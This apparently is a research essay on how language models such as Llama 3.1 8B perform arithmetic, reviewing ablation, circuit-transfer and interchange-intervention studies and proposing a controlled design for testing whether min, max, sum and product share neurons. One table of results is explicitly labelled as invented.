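Narrow neurons can contribute to a general operation, as Hindupur and colleagues found when studying how Qwen finds a maximum. A sum circuit built the same way would contain many heuristic neurons, but they would work together to carry out one general operation.

### What errors on unusual operands could show

A model that uses a collection of rules should fail on different problems from one that performs column addition. If a model has poor range rules for sums between 610 and 639, it should make more errors on both 310 + 315 and 27 + 598, which equal 625, than on sums just outside that range. A model that performs column addition unreliably should make more errors on 27 + 598, which requires two carries, than on 310 + 315, which requires none.

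Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's off-by-ten errors were no more common on problems with a carry, so these errors fit column addition poorly. A model would make such errors if it combined the correct last digit with a poor estimate of the sum's size, but also if it used the Clock algorithm and decoded the result incorrectly.

Nikankin and colleagues tested whether missing rules explain the errors in Llama3-8B. They compared 50 prompts that the model answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more relevant heuristic neurons on average, but those neurons promoted the correct answer slightly less. This result is evidence against the idea that the model simply lacks rules for some problems. It explains little else, because a lower logit for the correct answer is part of getting a problem wrong.

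Very large operands are a limited test because Llama 3 splits numbers above 999 into several tokens, so a failure on 700 + 600 could come from the change in format. A cleaner test would be to train a small model on addition and subtraction but withhold every addition whose answer is between 610 and 639. Those numbers would still appear as operands and as answers to subtractions, so the model would learn to read and write them.

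The model should fail on the missing additions if it has separate range rules for sums, and succeed if it has a general procedure for addition. But it might also succeed by reusing range neurons it learned from subtraction. To test for this, researchers would need to switch off the neurons that subtraction uses for those answers and see whether the model then fails on the missing additions. Such reuse would mean that sharing helped the model generalise even though the shared components were heuristics.

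## Which interventions test for a shared computation directly?

Researchers can use three interventions to test directly whether two tasks share a computation. Cross-ablation, the weakest, ablates one task's components and measures how much performance on other tasks drops. Circuit transfer, which is stronger, runs one task through another task's circuit. An interchange intervention, the strongest, moves an intermediate value from one task into another and checks for a specific answer. Interchange interventions have produced good evidence that Llama 3.1 8B uses one mechanism to add numbers, months and hours. No published study appears to have run any of these tests across min, max, sum and product.

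### Cross-ablation and dissociation

Suppose researchers ablate the sum circuit, and the model loses 60 percentage points of accuracy on sum but only 5 on max. This is a single dissociation, in which the damage affects one task much more than another. It could mean that max doesn't need those components, or only that sum is more fragile. Adding 3 and 7 requires their exact values, but approximate values are enough to find the larger. Damage to a component that reads the numbers for both tasks could therefore ruin sum and leave max almost intact.

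A double dissociation rules out the explanation that one task is simply more fragile than the other. For example, ablating the max circuit might lower the score on max by 50 points and on sum by only 5, while ablating the sum circuit hurts sum much more than max. Neuropsychologists reason the same way about brain injuries. *Vocabulary and the Brain* (2016) describes patients who can speak but not sing and others who can sing but not speak, which strongly indicates that the two abilities depend on different brain areas.

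Yu and Ananiadou's head ablations show a double dissociation in Llama 7B. Addition depends on head 17.22 and division on head 14.19, and removing either head has little effect on the other operation. The two operations could still use the same MLP blocks after those heads, so a double dissociation doesn't show that two tasks have nothing in common.

Ablation that damages both tasks is harder to interpret. The ablated components may perform a calculation that both tasks need, but they may also just read the list, or they may be used in almost every task, like many of the components in Li and Subramani's circuits.

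Shared components may also have different effects in different tasks. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for sets of attention heads whose removal gives a language model a chosen impairment, modelled on Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia. The sets found on two different tasks shared heads, but removing a set found on one task rarely produced the intended impairment on the other.

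### Circuit transfer

Cross-ablation ablates the components that one task uses to test whether another task needs them. Circuit transfer runs the second task with only those components to test whether they are enough, and cross-task faithfulness measures how well they preserve the model's behavior. Hanna and colleagues compared language tasks and found that this measure can detect similarities that component overlap misses.

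As with the string-editing circuits that Mondorf and colleagues tested, a low score may mean only that the circuit received the wrong instruction. If the max circuit answers 7 to "min of 3, 7 =", the model may still use one comparison for both tasks, with the max circuit lacking only the components that respond to the word "min". Circuit transfer can't distinguish this from separate selectors, which would also produce 7 because the max selector would be intact and the min selector would not.

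### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention tests a hypothesis about the steps of a calculation. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers, x + y + z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y and stores the result in a particular set of activations. To test it, researchers run the network on other numbers, x′, y′ and z′, and copy the values of those activations into the run on x, y and z. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now answer x′ + y′ + z.

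To test for sharing between tasks, researchers take a value the model computed in one task and insert it into another. For example, the donor prompt could be "4 + 5 =" and the recipient "(2 + 1) × 6 =", which normally gives 18. If the model stores both sums in the same form, replacing the recipient's 3 with the donor's 9 should change the answer to 9 × 6 = 54. Researchers state this prediction before running the test.

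| Answer after the swap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 54 | The model multiplied the inserted sum by 6 |
| 18 | The inserted activations made no difference, perhaps because the model stores the sum elsewhere |
| 9 | The swap carried over the donor's finished answer |
| Another number | The swap disrupted the calculation, or the two tasks store sums in different forms |

Correctly predicting the model's answer after an intervention is stronger evidence than a fall in accuracy, because many kinds of damage can make a model wrong but few would make it answer 54.

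The numbers should be chosen so that the predicted answer differs from the original one, since otherwise there is no way to see whether a swap worked. *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) used only pairs of prompts that met this condition. The predicted answer should also differ from the donor's. If the recipient were "max of 2 + 1 and 6 =", inserting 9 would produce the answer 9 whether the model compared 9 with 6 or just repeated the donor's answer.

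For min and max, the value to swap is the result of the comparison. Suppose the donor is "max of 3, 7 =", where the second number is both the larger one and the answer. Two recipients can show which of these facts an activation represents:

| Recipient | Original answer | Prediction if the activation means "the second number is larger" | Prediction if it means "the answer is the second number" |
|---|---|---|---|
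| min of 8, 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| min of 2, 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

The shared comparison hypothesis predicts that the answer changes for "min of 8, 2" and stays the same for "min of 2, 8". Researchers need both recipients because, with either one alone, one of the two predictions is no change.

Sum and product are harder to test in this way because 3 + 7 and 3 × 7 share no obvious intermediate value apart from the operands. Researchers could take the model's representation of 5 from a sum prompt and substitute it for the representation of 3 in the prompt 3 × 7. An answer of 35 would show that the model represents operands in the same form for both tasks, but not that the tasks share any arithmetic.

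A successful swap of a sum shows that later components can use the inserted value, but it doesn't show that the same components calculated the sum in both tasks. A model could have two separate adders that write their results in the same form. To rule this out, researchers also need to find the components that do the adding and ablate them.

### Months, weekdays and ordinary sums in Llama

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of test in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and the 24-hour clock, and ordinary sums of two numbers from 1 to 100.

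Earlier research had found that language models represent months and weekdays on circles, so Llama might have worked out which month is six months after August by moving six steps around a circle of 12 months. The group concluded that Llama instead treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. The model's mistakes fit this account. It answered every month question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 55% of those that went past December, even though going past December should be no harder than any other move on a circle.

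To find where the model combines the two inputs, the group used distributed alignment search (DAS). This method learns a small set of directions in the residual stream and swaps only the part of an activation that lies along them:

new activation = h + R(Rᵀh′ − Rᵀh)

Here h is the recipient's activation, h′ is the donor's and the columns of R are the learned directions. For example, swapping the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should give December, which is two months after October.

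On the month, weekday and hour questions, swapping the starting point or the number of steps gave the predicted answer 93% to 99% of the time. These swaps worked at the last position of the prompt, just before the MLP block in layer 18. After that block, the inputs were much harder to swap separately, but swapping the result worked 85% to 98% of the time, including for ordinary addition. Separate searches for each task all pointed to the same block. The evidence is weaker for ordinary addition, where swapping a single operand worked only 62% to 64% of the time.

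They then swapped results between tasks:

- **From addition to the calendar and clock.** Inserting the result of "6 + 8 =" into any month question should produce February. Predictions of this kind succeeded at least 40% of the time on all three tasks, and for months about as often as the model normally answers correctly.
- **From months to addition.** Inserting the result of "six months after August" into an addition prompt should produce 14. The model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and the swap never made a month more likely.

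The extra 100 was unexpected. Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama doesn't represent the hundreds digit in month questions because the sums are always small. The swaps also distinguished between 3 and 15, although both correspond to March. Llama often got the sum right even when it got the month wrong. For questions it had answered incorrectly, 63% of the swaps produced the correct sum, such as 30 for "twenty months after October".

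Swaps between tasks are better evidence of sharing than swaps within a task, even though swaps within a task succeed more often. DAS trains its directions to produce the predicted answers within a task, so some of that success comes from the training. But the training never included a swap from an addition prompt to a month question.

The weekday results are less convincing. With Monday as 1, the sums that the group recovered from weekday questions were 4 too high, so they counted Monday as 5 when they inserted sums into weekday questions. In another experiment, they got the most consistent results by counting Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. Choosing the numbering after seeing some of the results makes the predictions less impressive, and the group acknowledges that this part is messy. The weekday results also illustrate how a swap can fail even when two tasks share a mechanism,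 because researchers may be wrong about how one task encodes its inputs.

### The neurons that do the adding

Feucht and colleagues also looked for neurons in the layer-18 block whose output vectors lay largely along the directions for the result. They found 28 for addition, about 0.2% of the block's neurons. These 28 included all 16 neurons they found for months, all 15 for weekdays, and 25 of the 26 for hours.

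The addition set contains all 16 month neurons, but it has 28 neurons in total, so the Jaccard index between the two sets is only 16/28 = 0.57. The addition neurons missing from the month and weekday sets track longer cycles, which matter mainly for large sums. The moderate index therefore seems to reflect the range of numbers in each task, not a difference in method.

The group then set either these 28 neurons or all the other neurons in the block to zero:

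| Task | Normal accuracy | The 28 neurons set to zero | All other neurons in the block set to zero | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |

The last three rows cover questions with steps of up to one full cycle, such as 12 months. Together with the swaps, these results are strong evidence that one group of neurons performs addition for several tasks. But the ablation tests only use tasks that involve addition, so they don't show whether the neurons are also important for multiplication, finding a maximum or ordinary text.

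Each neuron's activation repeats with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and the neuron writes to a circle with the same period. For 18 + 4, the outputs of the period-5 neurons add up to a vector that points to 2 on their circle, because 22 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The other groups do the same for their own periods, and the positions on all the circles together determine the answer, 22. Each neuron resembles the modulo heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3, but the neurons calculate a sum as a group.

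The neurons may also perform the multiplication that Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected in the Clock algorithm but could not find. Each neuron in Llama's MLP blocks multiplies two quantities. On the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons had one quantity that depended mainly on the starting hour and another that depended mainly on the number of hours to add. In ordinary addition, however, both quantities depended on both operands in all 28 neurons, so the match with the Clock algorithm is incomplete.

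In a separate experiment, the group trained linear probes on addition prompts to read the sum's position on each circle, then used the probes to change the sum in the other tasks. For "four months after March", changing the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. These changes worked well on average but largely failed on some prompts, including "three months after January". The researchers also had to make the circles ten times their natural size. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a post about the same research, calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" because of this.

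The study covers one model and does not explain how Llama converts 14 to February. It also omits questions such as "what month is four months before July?", which could show whether subtraction uses the same 28 neurons.

### Values that a model represents but doesn't use

Finding an intermediate value in a model's activations is much weaker evidence than swapping it. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, demonstrated the difference with small transformers that extract a single digit of a number written in another base. Given a number N, a base B and a digit position D, the correct answer is

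y = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

where the brackets mean rounding down. For example, 255 is 15 × 16 + 15, so in base 16 its digit at position 1 is 15. The formula suggests a procedure: compute Bᴰ, divide N by it, round down and take the remainder after division by B.

The two researchers trained three 10-layer models on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. The models averaged 99.83% on combinations of numbers and bases not seen in training. Linear probes could read the intermediate values from the activations at the position of D, the last part of the prompt before the answer. The probes explained nearly all the variation in Bᴰ and 96% of the variation in N / Bᴰ. A linear formula based on N, B and D explained only 50% of the variation in N / Bᴰ, so the probes did not rely only on a simple correlation with the inputs.

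This evidence does not establish that the models follow the procedure, because the intermediate values were also fairly easy to read from untrained networks with random weights. At the position of D, training closed at most about 33% of the gap between the untrained networks' score for N / Bᴰ and a perfect score.

To find out what the models used, Darade and Thorat first blocked the output positions from attending to D. Blocking this route in layers 4 to 9 had almost no effect, but extending the block to layers 1 to 9 reduced accuracy to 35%. The models therefore needed information from D early on. Some of the intermediate values were already readable by then, so this test didn't settle whether the models used them.

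The decisive test replaced everything that the output positions read from D with the corresponding information from a donor prompt. Suppose the task is to find digit 1 in base 16, for 255 in the original prompt and 100 in the donor. The original quotient rounds down to 15 and the donor's to 6. If the output positions read the quotient from D, the answer should change from 15 to 6.

| What differed in the donor prompt | Kept the original answer | Changed to the donor's answer |
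|---|---|---|
| The number N | 100% | 0% |
| The base B | 100% | 0% |
| The digit position D | 0% | 99.84% |

The output positions used only the digit position, although the quotient was readable from the same activations. A search for the important attention connections gave a similar result. Keeping about 20% of the candidate connections preserved 93.4% accuracy. In these circuits, N, B and D travelled mostly by separate routes and came together only at the output positions.

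Darade and Thorat's results show that the models don't calculate the quotient at D and then send it to the output. The output positions might still do the division themselves, so Darade and Thorat don't claim that the models never follow the formula. Similarly, if a probe can read 10 from a language model's activations while the model multiplies 3 by 7, the model may have added the numbers without using the sum. To find out, researchers would need to replace the 10 with another sum and check whether the product changes.

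### Can an unnatural activation give the right answer?

All of these tests can put a model into a state that no ordinary prompt produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found such states with several common methods, including DAS. The paper gives a geometric explanation. Suppose a model's natural activations all lie within a circle of radius 1, and two of them are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre.

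This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference. But an unnatural activation can also trigger a pathway that ordinary prompts leave dormant, and that pathway might produce the predicted answer. In the earlier example, the model could answer 54 even if it doesn't normally use a shared sum. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Makelov and colleagues showed that swapping selected directions can succeed through a dormant pathway, while Wu and colleagues disputed how common the problem is in practice.

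Of the experiments on Llama, steering is the most likely to create an unnatural state because it makes the circles ten times their natural size, so its results deserve the least weight. The swaps between tasks use values from real prompts, though combining parts of two activations can still produce an unusual one. A dormant pathway would also have to turn many different sums into the right months, and it seems more likely that the model normally uses those sums.

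Grant and colleagues propose adding a training objective to DAS that keeps the swapped activations closer to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, it reduced divergence from natural activations without making the swaps less accurate. But *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* points out that this objective reduces divergence in general and doesn't specifically target harmful divergence.

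## How should a study with proper controls be designed?

An interchange intervention only works if researchers know which activation to swap. Attribution overlap could help them find it for min, max, sum and product, if the study rules out the other causes of high and low overlap. No published study appears to have carried out the design proposed below.

The study uses Llama 3.1 8B, which represents any whole number up to 999 as one token. Each list contains two different numbers from 2 to 31. That gives 435 pairs, or 870 lists counting both orders. The largest product is 930, so every answer is a single token.

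### Change only the operation word

Each list appears in four prompts that differ in one word: "min of 3, 7 =", "max of 3, 7 =", "sum of 3, 7 =" and "product of 3, 7 =". If other words differed too, low overlap between max and sum might come from those words rather than the operation.

That effect can be very large, according to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026). They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts testing subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups, although every prompt tested the same rule of grammar.

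Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found much less sensitivity to wording. When they paraphrased the prompts for two other tasks, the resulting circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.80. They built each circuit from a whole dataset rather than a single prompt, which may have averaged out some of the differences. Until it is clear how much wording matters, researchers should use at least two templates, such as "max of 3, 7 =" and "3, 7: max =", and compare operations only within a template.

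The main analysis should include only lists for which the model gets all four answers right, because a circuit for wrong answers may not reflect a working method. The model will probably get products wrong most often, so the remaining lists will tend to contain smaller numbers. The researchers should therefore also report results for all lists.

Using identical lists also lets researchers separate the effect of the numbers from the effect of the operation. Suppose the important neurons for "max of 3, 7" overlap more with those for "min of 3, 7" than with those for "max of 20, 12". The neurons then depend more on the numbers than on the operation, and low overlap between two operations' circuits would be weak evidence about whether the operations share a method.

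### Hold the answer fixed

Most lists have four different answers, so neurons that promote a particular number lower the overlap between operations. Some lists avoid this problem because two operations give the same answer:

| Operations | Lists on which they agree | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Max and product | 1 and any larger number | 1, 7 → 7 |
| Max and sum | 0 and any other number | 0, 7 → 7 |
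| Min and max | Two equal numbers | 7, 7 → 7 |
| Min and product | 0 and any other number; 1, 1 | 0, 7 → 0 |
| Sum and product | Only 0, 0 and 2, 2 | 2, 2 → 4 |
| Min and sum | Only 0, 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

For max and product, researchers could use 1, 7 as the clean list and 1, 9 as the corrupted one. Both answers change from 7 to 9, so the metric for both operations is the logit of 7 minus the logit of 9. The same approach fails for min and product because changing 0, 7 to 0, 9 leaves both answers at 0.

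These lists are unusual, though. A model could answer "product of 1, 7" by copying the 7 without multiplying, and it doesn't need to compare two equal numbers. High overlap might therefore come from a shortcut that the model uses only on these lists.

A second set of prompts can hold the answer fixed without special lists. For example, the min of 12 and 20, the max of 5 and 12, the sum of 5 and 7, and the product of 3 and 4 are all 12. The operands differ between operations, which could lower the overlap. If overlap is higher on both sets than on ordinary lists, differing answers probably explain part of the low overlap on ordinary lists.

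### Corrupt the operands or the operation word?

Changing "max of 3, 7" to "max of 4, 9" does not reveal components that read only the operation word, and changing it to "sum of 3, 7" does not reveal components that process the numbers the same way for both operations.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) argues that neither choice is correct in general, because the ablation partly defines the task. Its clearest example is a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known exactly, because a compiler called Tracr generated its weights from a short program. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x".

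One connection in this model carries only information about positions. Replacing its activation with one from another prompt (patching) has no effect, because the positions are the same in every prompt. Setting the activation to zero (zero ablation) destroys the information. The connection therefore counts as part of the circuit under zero ablation but not under patching.

An earlier study defined the correct circuit by zero ablation but searched for it with three methods based on patching, and all three seemed to miss part of it. When Miller and colleagues instead defined the circuit by patching and adapted the methods to score connections, all three found it perfectly.

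In the study of min, max, sum and product, the operation word stays the same when only the operands change. The researchers should therefore test corruptions that change the operands and corruptions that change the operation word, and report the two sets of results separately. High overlap when the operands change would suggest that the model processes numbers in similar ways for two operations, even if it uses different components to select each operation.

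When researchers corrupt the word to find the "max" and "min" circuits, they should change it to a third operation, such as "sum", in both cases. If they swapped "max" and "min" instead, they would compare the same two prompts in opposite directions. Every activation would change by the same amount in both comparisons, so the overlap would tend to be high whatever the model does. However, using "sum" for both makes components active only for sum appear in both comparisons, so the researchers should repeat the test with "product" to see whether the result depends on the third operation.

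### Settle the faithfulness measure in advance

Miller and colleagues also tested how much faithfulness depends on the details of the measurement. They used a published circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. In the original study, the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference, with the heads outside the circuit set to their average activations and each token position treated separately.

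When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of whole heads, the score rose, with a median well over 100%. The score fell when they replaced the heads' activations with those from other prompts instead of averages, and when they stopped distinguishing between positions. The model and the proposed circuit were the same throughout. Trying several ablation methods and reporting the best result could make almost any circuit look good, so researchers running a new study should choose one method before they see the results and use it for every operation.

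The order of averaging and dividing matters too. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Adding the values first and then dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 4/4.1, or 98%. Dividing on each prompt first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. In the real data, Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

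They take the wide spread as a sign that the circuit doesn't match the model on many prompts, even if it does on average. Wu and colleagues consider the spread largely harmless. In their experiments, extreme scores usually came from prompts where the corruption barely changed the full model's output, so the denominator was close to zero. The absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts.

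This explains the most extreme scores well, but it doesn't show that the circuit is accurate on the other prompts. The researchers should therefore average before dividing and also report the absolute gap for each prompt. Kisako and colleagues divided before averaging, and warn that small denominators can inflate their scores.

### Comparison tasks

Three kinds of comparison help to explain where the overlap comes from:

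| Comparison | Example | Answer | In common with "max of 3, 7 =" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same operation in words | max of three, seven = | seven | The operation |
| Copying | last of 3, 7 = | 7 | Reading and writing numbers |
| Unrelated task | category of rose, tulip = | flower | The prompt format |

The version with numbers written as words shows how much overlap to expect when the operation is the same but the symbols differ. If max in digits and max in words have a Jaccard index of only 0.30, then an index of 0.25 between max and min is high.

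A copying task tests whether the operations overlap only because they all read numbers from a list and write a number as the answer. It is an especially strict control for min and max, since they also return a number from the list. The task should include prompts to copy the first number and prompts to copy the last. Because every pair appears in both orders, the number to copy will be the larger of the two in half the prompts.

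The category task tests whether the overlap comes from the template, or from components that the model uses for almost any prompt. The corrupted version could be "category of salmon, trout =", with the answer "fish". If the model needs worked examples in its prompt for any of these tasks, every task should have the same number.

### How much overlap is possible?

The study should use single MLP neurons as its main unit, because whole MLP blocks appear in the circuits for almost every task. It should analyse attention heads separately. The researchers could make every circuit the same size by averaging each neuron's absolute score over all prompts and keeping a fixed number of the highest-scoring neurons. The null baseline should match the circuits in component type and, for a stricter comparison, in layer.

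The overlap between two operations also has an upper limit below 1, because circuits for the same operation vary with the prompts. Méloux and colleagues measured this variation for three language tasks in three models. They made 100 datasets for each task by resampling the original prompts with replacement, and found a circuit from each. The average Jaccard index between circuits for the same task was 0.56.

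They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if this average is above 0.8. That standard is hard for small circuits to meet. In one model, some of their circuits had only six connections, and two circuits of that size that share all but one connection have a Jaccard index of 5/7, or 0.71. It makes more sense to compare each result with the noise ceiling for the same operations and circuit size.

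To measure the noise ceiling for max, the researchers would randomly split the 435 pairs into halves, keeping both orders of each pair in the same half, and find a max circuit from each half. The overlap between the two circuits is the ceiling. They would repeat this for many random splits and for every operation. To compare min with max, they should take the min circuit from one half and the max circuit from the other. If both came from the same half, chance features of those pairs could affect both circuits and make the operations look more alike than they are.

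The noise ceiling can then replace 1 as the maximum in the correction for chance:

adjusted overlap = (overlap − null baseline) / (noise ceiling − null baseline)

If min and max have a Jaccard index of 0.45, the baseline is 0.01, and the average ceiling for the two operations is 0.60, the adjusted overlap is (0.45 − 0.01)/(0.60 − 0.01) = 0.75.

### Would another method give the same result?

A more stable attribution method raises the noise ceiling, which makes real differences between operations easier to detect. Wu and colleagues propose one called CEAP. It multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation during that step, then adds the results, whereas EAP-IG multiplies an average gradient by the total change in activation.

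Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 0.2 in the first step and to 2 in the second. The metric rises by the same amount until the activation reaches 0.2 and is flat after that, so the gradients are 1 and 0 and the true effect is 0.2. EAP-IG gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, while CEAP gives 0.2 × 1 + 1.8 × 0 = 0.2.

Wu and colleagues tested CEAP on four separate samples of 1,000 prompts, with no shared prompts, from a dataset of about 10,000. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's. The researchers scored connections, so the advantage may not hold for neurons.

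CEAP and EAP-IG are too similar to serve as independent checks on each other. RelP would be a better second method, although its fixed attention weights could hide components that matter for min and max. Li and Subramani found that RelP and EAP-IG often pick different components, so researchers shouldn't expect the same neurons from both. They should check whether both methods rank the pairs of operations in the same order, for example whether both find more overlap between min and max than between sum and product.

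Smaller choices can matter just as much. For a greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues switched from summing scores across prompts to taking the median, and also changed how they ablated components. One version gave a circuit of 28 connections and the other gave 10. The two circuits shared only three connections (a Jaccard index of 0.086), yet their outputs differed from the full model's on similar shares of prompts, 19% and 20%.

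Researchers should repeat the analysis for a range of circuit sizes, perhaps from 0.1% to 10% of neurons, and plot the overlap at each size next to the baseline and the noise ceiling. A difference between operations that appears at only one size is weak evidence.

Researchers can compute confidence intervals over prompts by resampling the 435 pairs, keeping together all prompts that use the same pair. Saving every prompt's scores avoids rerunning the model. Uncertainty about whether the result holds across models is harder to reduce. Five models that all show the same ordering are reasonable evidence, since five fair coins all land heads only 3% of the time, but a base model and its instruction-tuned version shouldn't count as two independent results.

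The study would need a modest amount of computing. Kisako and colleagues needed about five hours on one GPU to score the connections for each task, with 500 prompt pairs, and about 20 hours to test ten circuits on ten tasks. This design has 11 tasks if copying the first number and copying the last number count separately. At similar rates, one model would take about 80 GPU-hours for each combination of template and corruption type.

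### Subtract the shared core

Researchers can measure how much of the overlap between two operations is specific to them by removing the neurons that also belong to the comparison tasks' circuits. Suppose the sum and product circuits have 2,000 neurons each and share 920, for a Jaccard index of 920/3,080 = 0.30. In each circuit, 1,000 neurons also belong to the copying or category circuits, including 840 of the 920 shared neurons. Removing them leaves 1,000 neurons per operation, of which 80 are shared, and the index falls to 80/1,920 = 0.04.

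Most of the original overlap would then come from neurons that the model also uses to copy numbers or handle the prompt format. Removing the category neurons first and the copying neurons second would show how much each group contributes to the overlap. The null baseline and noise ceiling need recalculating because the remaining sets are smaller.

The cutoff for the comparison circuits should be looser than for the operations, for example the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.5%. Otherwise a neuron that narrowly misses the copying circuit would count as specific to arithmetic. But subtraction can also remove too much, because a neuron that helps with copying might separately help to compare 3 with 7. A very loose cutoff would remove many such neurons. The researchers should try several cutoffs and also report whether sum overlaps more with product than with copying, which is a simpler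 comparison.

Ablation can test whether the remaining shared neurons matter. If they perform part of both operations, ablating them should reduce accuracy on both more than ablating random neurons does, but have little effect on copying or categories.

Li and Subramani drew their random sets from outside the circuit and matched them in size and component type. This works well for neurons, which are plentiful, but can fail for whole MLP blocks. If a circuit contains 22 of the 26 blocks in Gemma 2 2B, only four are left, too few to match the circuit's size.

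The size of the damage depends on the method of ablation. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish between deleting information and "spoofing", where the replacement activation misleads later layers. For example, setting a neuron to zero might make the model treat the list 3, 7 as a different list. To reduce spoofing, they replace the activation with a constant trained to do as little damage as possible. On indirect object identification, ablating the typical component with this constant did 11% as much damage as ablating it with zero, and 33% as much as ablating it with the average activation.

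Li and Subramani got similar results whether they ablated with zeros or with averages, but both methods could have distorted the models' outputs in the same way. The final ablation of the shared neurons should therefore use the trained constant.

### Hold out operands

The measures so far assess sharing across tasks. To determine whether the operations are general, researchers also need to test the circuit on operands they didn't use to find it, since they can't remove examples like 3 × 7 from a pretrained model's training data.

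Researchers would find the product circuit using some pairs of numbers and measure its faithfulness on others. If the model stores each product in separate neurons, a circuit found without the pair (3, 7) should fail on that pair, even if the search included many other pairs containing a 3 or a 7. A model that uses partial rules would still pass this test, because each rule covers many pairs.

To test for partial rules, the researchers should hold out a whole range of answers, such as products from 200 to 299, when they search for the circuit. The circuit they find would lack any neurons that respond only to that range. It should fail on the held-out products if the model multiplies with narrow range rules, and work on them if the model uses a general procedure. For min and max, the held-out answers could be 14 to 17.

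A general procedure could also fail this test if the model represents different numbers with different neurons. To control for this, researchers would find a copying circuit using prompts with no numbers in the 200s, then test it on prompts such as "first of 240, 7 =". If copying still works but multiplication doesn't, the problem is probably in the multiplication rather than in how the model represents the number.

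The model may still have memorised all of these inputs during training, so the tests don't replace the experiment on a small model trained with some answers withheld.

### Try the method on models with known circuits

Before interpreting any results from Llama, the researchers should check that their method gives the right answer on models whose algorithm they already know. Tracr can compile such models, but their weights look very different from trained ones. The blog post *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* describes an alternative, which is to train a transformer to implement a planned algorithm.

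The training has three goals. The model should give the right answers, interchange interventions should change those answers as the planned algorithm predicts, and swapping the activations of components with no role in the algorithm should leave the answers unchanged.

Evan used this method to put several circuits into one model, for tasks such as checking whether brackets balance and removing repeated letters. A token at the start of each prompt identifies the task. The circuits pass through the same MLP blocks but use different attention heads. Evan had hoped to produce neurons that serve several tasks but did not have time to check whether the models contained any.

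For the present study, researchers could train three kinds of model:

- **One comparison.** The same neurons compare the two numbers for both min and max.
- **Two comparisons in one block.** Min and max use different neurons in the same MLP block.
- **Two comparisons in different blocks.** Min and max share only the components that read and write numbers.

The method should show overlap after subtraction only in the first kind. The model with two comparisons in one block is the hardest test, because an analysis of whole MLP blocks would show the same overlap there as in the model with one comparison. Evan's method controls what each block does, so researchers would have to extend it to assign particular neurons to each comparison.

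A method should work on these models before researchers trust it on Llama, but it could still fail there because each neuron may serve many more tasks.

### How to read the results

**All the results in this table are invented.** They continue the example in which each circuit has 2,000 neurons. Overlaps are Jaccard indices, and the values for the two operations in a pair are averaged.

| Invented measurement | Min and max | Sum and product |
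|---|---|---|
| Null baseline | Below 0.01 | Below 0.01 |
| Noise ceiling | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Overlap between the two operations | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Overlap with copying | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Overlap with the category task | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Overlap between the operations after subtraction | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Accuracy lost after ablating the remaining shared neurons | 50 points | 3 points |
| Accuracy lost on copying after the same ablation | 4 points | 2 points |
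| Accuracy lost after ablating matched random neurons | 2 points | 2 points |
| Faithfulness on held-out pairs | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Faithfulness on a held-out range of answers | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness of copying on the same range | 0.88 | 0.88 |

If two operations share a calculation, they should still overlap after subtraction, and ablating the remaining shared neurons should damage both. Min and max fit this pattern. Ablating their shared neurons lowers their accuracy by 50 points but copying accuracy by only four, so the neurons probably do more than read and write numbers. Sum and product don't fit, since ablating their remaining shared neurons does little more damage than ablating random ones.

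If the tasks share only number handling, most of the overlap should disappear when the researchers subtract the comparison circuits, and copying should account for most of the fall. The overlap between sum and product fits this pattern, falling from 0.30 to 0.04. Without the copying task, the researchers could easily have mistaken an overlap more than 30 times the null baseline for evidence of shared arithmetic.

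If the operations shared only general-purpose components that the model uses for everything, sum should overlap with the category task about as much as with product. Sum's overlap index is 0.06 with the category task and 0.30 with product, so this explanation fails. It also fails for min and max.

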